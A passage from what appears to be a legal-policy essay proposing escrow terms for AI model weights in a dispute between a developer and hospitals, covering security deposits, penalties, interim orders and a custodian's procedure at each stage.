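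The agreement should set the monthly sum in advance, because otherwise the hospitals might spend years proving what they lost through a slower referral. In the stapler case, which involved a $5 million bond, Posner observed that a bond only caps damages, which the winner still has to prove. The monthly sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because courts often refuse to enforce a penalty.

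Security also affects whether the custodian should release the weights. Bray would count only the harm that a final judgment can't repair. If the developer's deposit would fully repay half of the hospitals' losses, only $24 million of the $48 million counts towards *D*, and the 12-month threshold rises from 0.68 to 0.81. A first ruling at 0.8 then falls just short of the threshold. The deposit therefore strengthens the developer's case for a freeze, which seems right.

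Bray describes a similar arrangement, a "no-injunction bond", which a defendant posts to avoid an order against it. Such a bond works if the hospitals' losses are mainly wages for extra staff, but it doesn't protect a patient whose referral is late. The agreement should list the uses that must continue whatever the developer pays, including emergency referrals.

One objection is that a small developer with a good case may not have $12 million to deposit for a complete freeze. It could instead allow the hospitals limited access, which would do it little harm if the machines are secure. If a developer insists that limited access is too dangerous but won't deposit anything to prevent it, it probably doesn't believe its own claim.

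A party that objects without any reasonable basis should pay a penalty on top of the security. California's law on house deposits applies this test to refusals to release the money. Its penalties are too small to deter an AI developer, so for weights the penalty could be the hospitals' legal fees plus twice the agreed monthly sum.

Under the same statute, reproduced by FindLaw, signing the release or accepting the money doesn't by itself cancel the sale contract. An agreement about weights should likewise provide that a developer admits nothing by allowing limited access and that the hospitals give up nothing by accepting it, because otherwise each side's lawyers will advise their client to refuse.

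The hospitals should also bear some of the risk. In English law, a party that gets an interim order normally promises to pay for the harm if the order turns out to be wrong. Hoffmann doubted that the Jamaican company could have kept such a promise, so the hospitals should deposit money or provide insurance against misuse during limited access. They should also pay the developer's costs if their demand was baseless.

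### What the custodian should do at each stage

The following procedure is an inference from ordinary escrow, construction adjudication and the law on interim orders. No court, government or escrow company has published one like it for model weights, and the deadlines are suggestions. It assumes that the custodian can run the model itself.

| Event | The copy | Limited access | Security and penalties |
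|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stays with the custodian | Not yet | The hospitals swear to the facts |
| No objection within five business days | Goes to the hospitals | Unnecessary | None |
| Objection | Stays | Starts within two business days, unless the developer pays for a freeze | The developer deposits three months' agreed losses if it wants a freeze |
| Interim ruling | Stays, unless the ruling orders a release | Follows the ruling | The party that benefits provides security |
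| First ruling for the hospitals | Stays while limited access works | Starts or continues | The developer can no longer buy a freeze |
| First ruling for the developer | Stays | Ends after ten business days, unless a tribunal extends it | The security stays in place until the final ruling |
| Final ruling | The custodian releases or deletes it within five business days | Ends, unless it is what the winner was promised | The custodian pays out the security and any penalty |
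| Contradictory rulings | Stays | Continues as before, if the law allows | Nothing is paid out |
| Host-government ban | Stays, if the law allows | Stops only as far as the ban requires | The developer's payments for delay stop |

The objection window is shorter than in most software escrows because the hospitals are already without the model, and because a developer that has just stopped serving a customer should know why. If the developer objects, it must also start an arbitration. The arbitrator has 28 days to give a first ruling, plus another 14 if the developer agrees.

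The custodian checks only the papers and the deposit, so it never has to estimate *p*. The agreement has to turn the thresholds into tests that a tribunal can apply. In the example, the low threshold for limited access is close to Bray's requirement that a party show a serious question about who is right before getting any interim order. The threshold for a copy is closer to the "high degree of assurance" that Hoffmann thought a judge might want before making an order likely to cause lasting harm. The match is rough, but arbitrators are used to phrases like these and don't usually express their findings as percentages.

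If an interim ruling orders the custodian to hand over a copy, the custodian should tell the developer at once and ask the tribunal or a court for a pause. It should be especially careful if the developer had no chance to argue against the order. Hoffmann would allow an order without notice only where a warning would let the other side defeat it, or where there was no time to give one. He noted that even a phone call is better than nothing. If the tribunal refuses a pause, the custodian should ask it to limit the release to hardware that can block copying. If a court then tells the custodian to go ahead, the custodian has to obey.

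Interim orders should also expire. Bray suggests time limits and milestones, so that the parties have to return with better information. A 60-day order for limited access would give the arbitrator a record of how many referrals the model handled, whether anybody tried to misuse it and how much the hospitals depended on it. That record should make both sides' claims about *W* and *D* easier to check.

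Under this procedure, a first ruling for the hospitals doesn't get them a copy of the weights. They would have good reason to object if their limited access were slow or unreliable, so the agreement should define a working service, for example one that is available 99% of the time and answers within ten seconds. If the custodian can't provide that service for five days in a row, the first ruling entitles the hospitals to a copy, provided the appeal still has at least a year to run and the agreement doesn't class the model as too dangerous to hand over. This also gives the developer a reason to help the custodian keep the model running.

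If the arbitrator instead rules for the developer and *p* falls to, say, 0.15, limited access is no longer worth its risk. The hospitals can use the ten business days to ask for an extension or arrange a replacement.

When two tribunals disagree, the custodian should follow the one named in the agreement, unless a court with power over the custodian orders otherwise. Until it knows which ruling to follow, it should release no copy of the weights and leave any limited access unchanged. Cutting off that access whenever a second ruling arrived would reward a party for finding a friendly court abroad.

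If a government bans use of the model, the custodian should keep serving anyone the order doesn't cover instead of switching everything off. It should also give notice, apply for a licence and pause the deadlines, as it would if the law forbade sending a copy. If the developer didn't cause the ban, it shouldn't pay for the delay, although the hospitals will suffer just as much as if it had.

If Switzerland imposes the ban, the custodian has to stop, and the hospitals' access depends on whether the parties arranged a second site elsewhere. An American ban is harder to handle, because the Swiss custodian may be free to continue under Swiss law while the developer is forbidden to help. The agreement can't exempt the developer from the ban, but it can require the developer to hand over, on the day of the deposit, everything needed to run the model, so that limited access doesn't depend on its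 later cooperation.

Finally, the agreement has to give a custodian that follows these steps as much protection as ordinary escrow terms give an agent that does nothing. Otherwise, the custodian would freeze the weights as soon as the developer threatened to sue over limited access.
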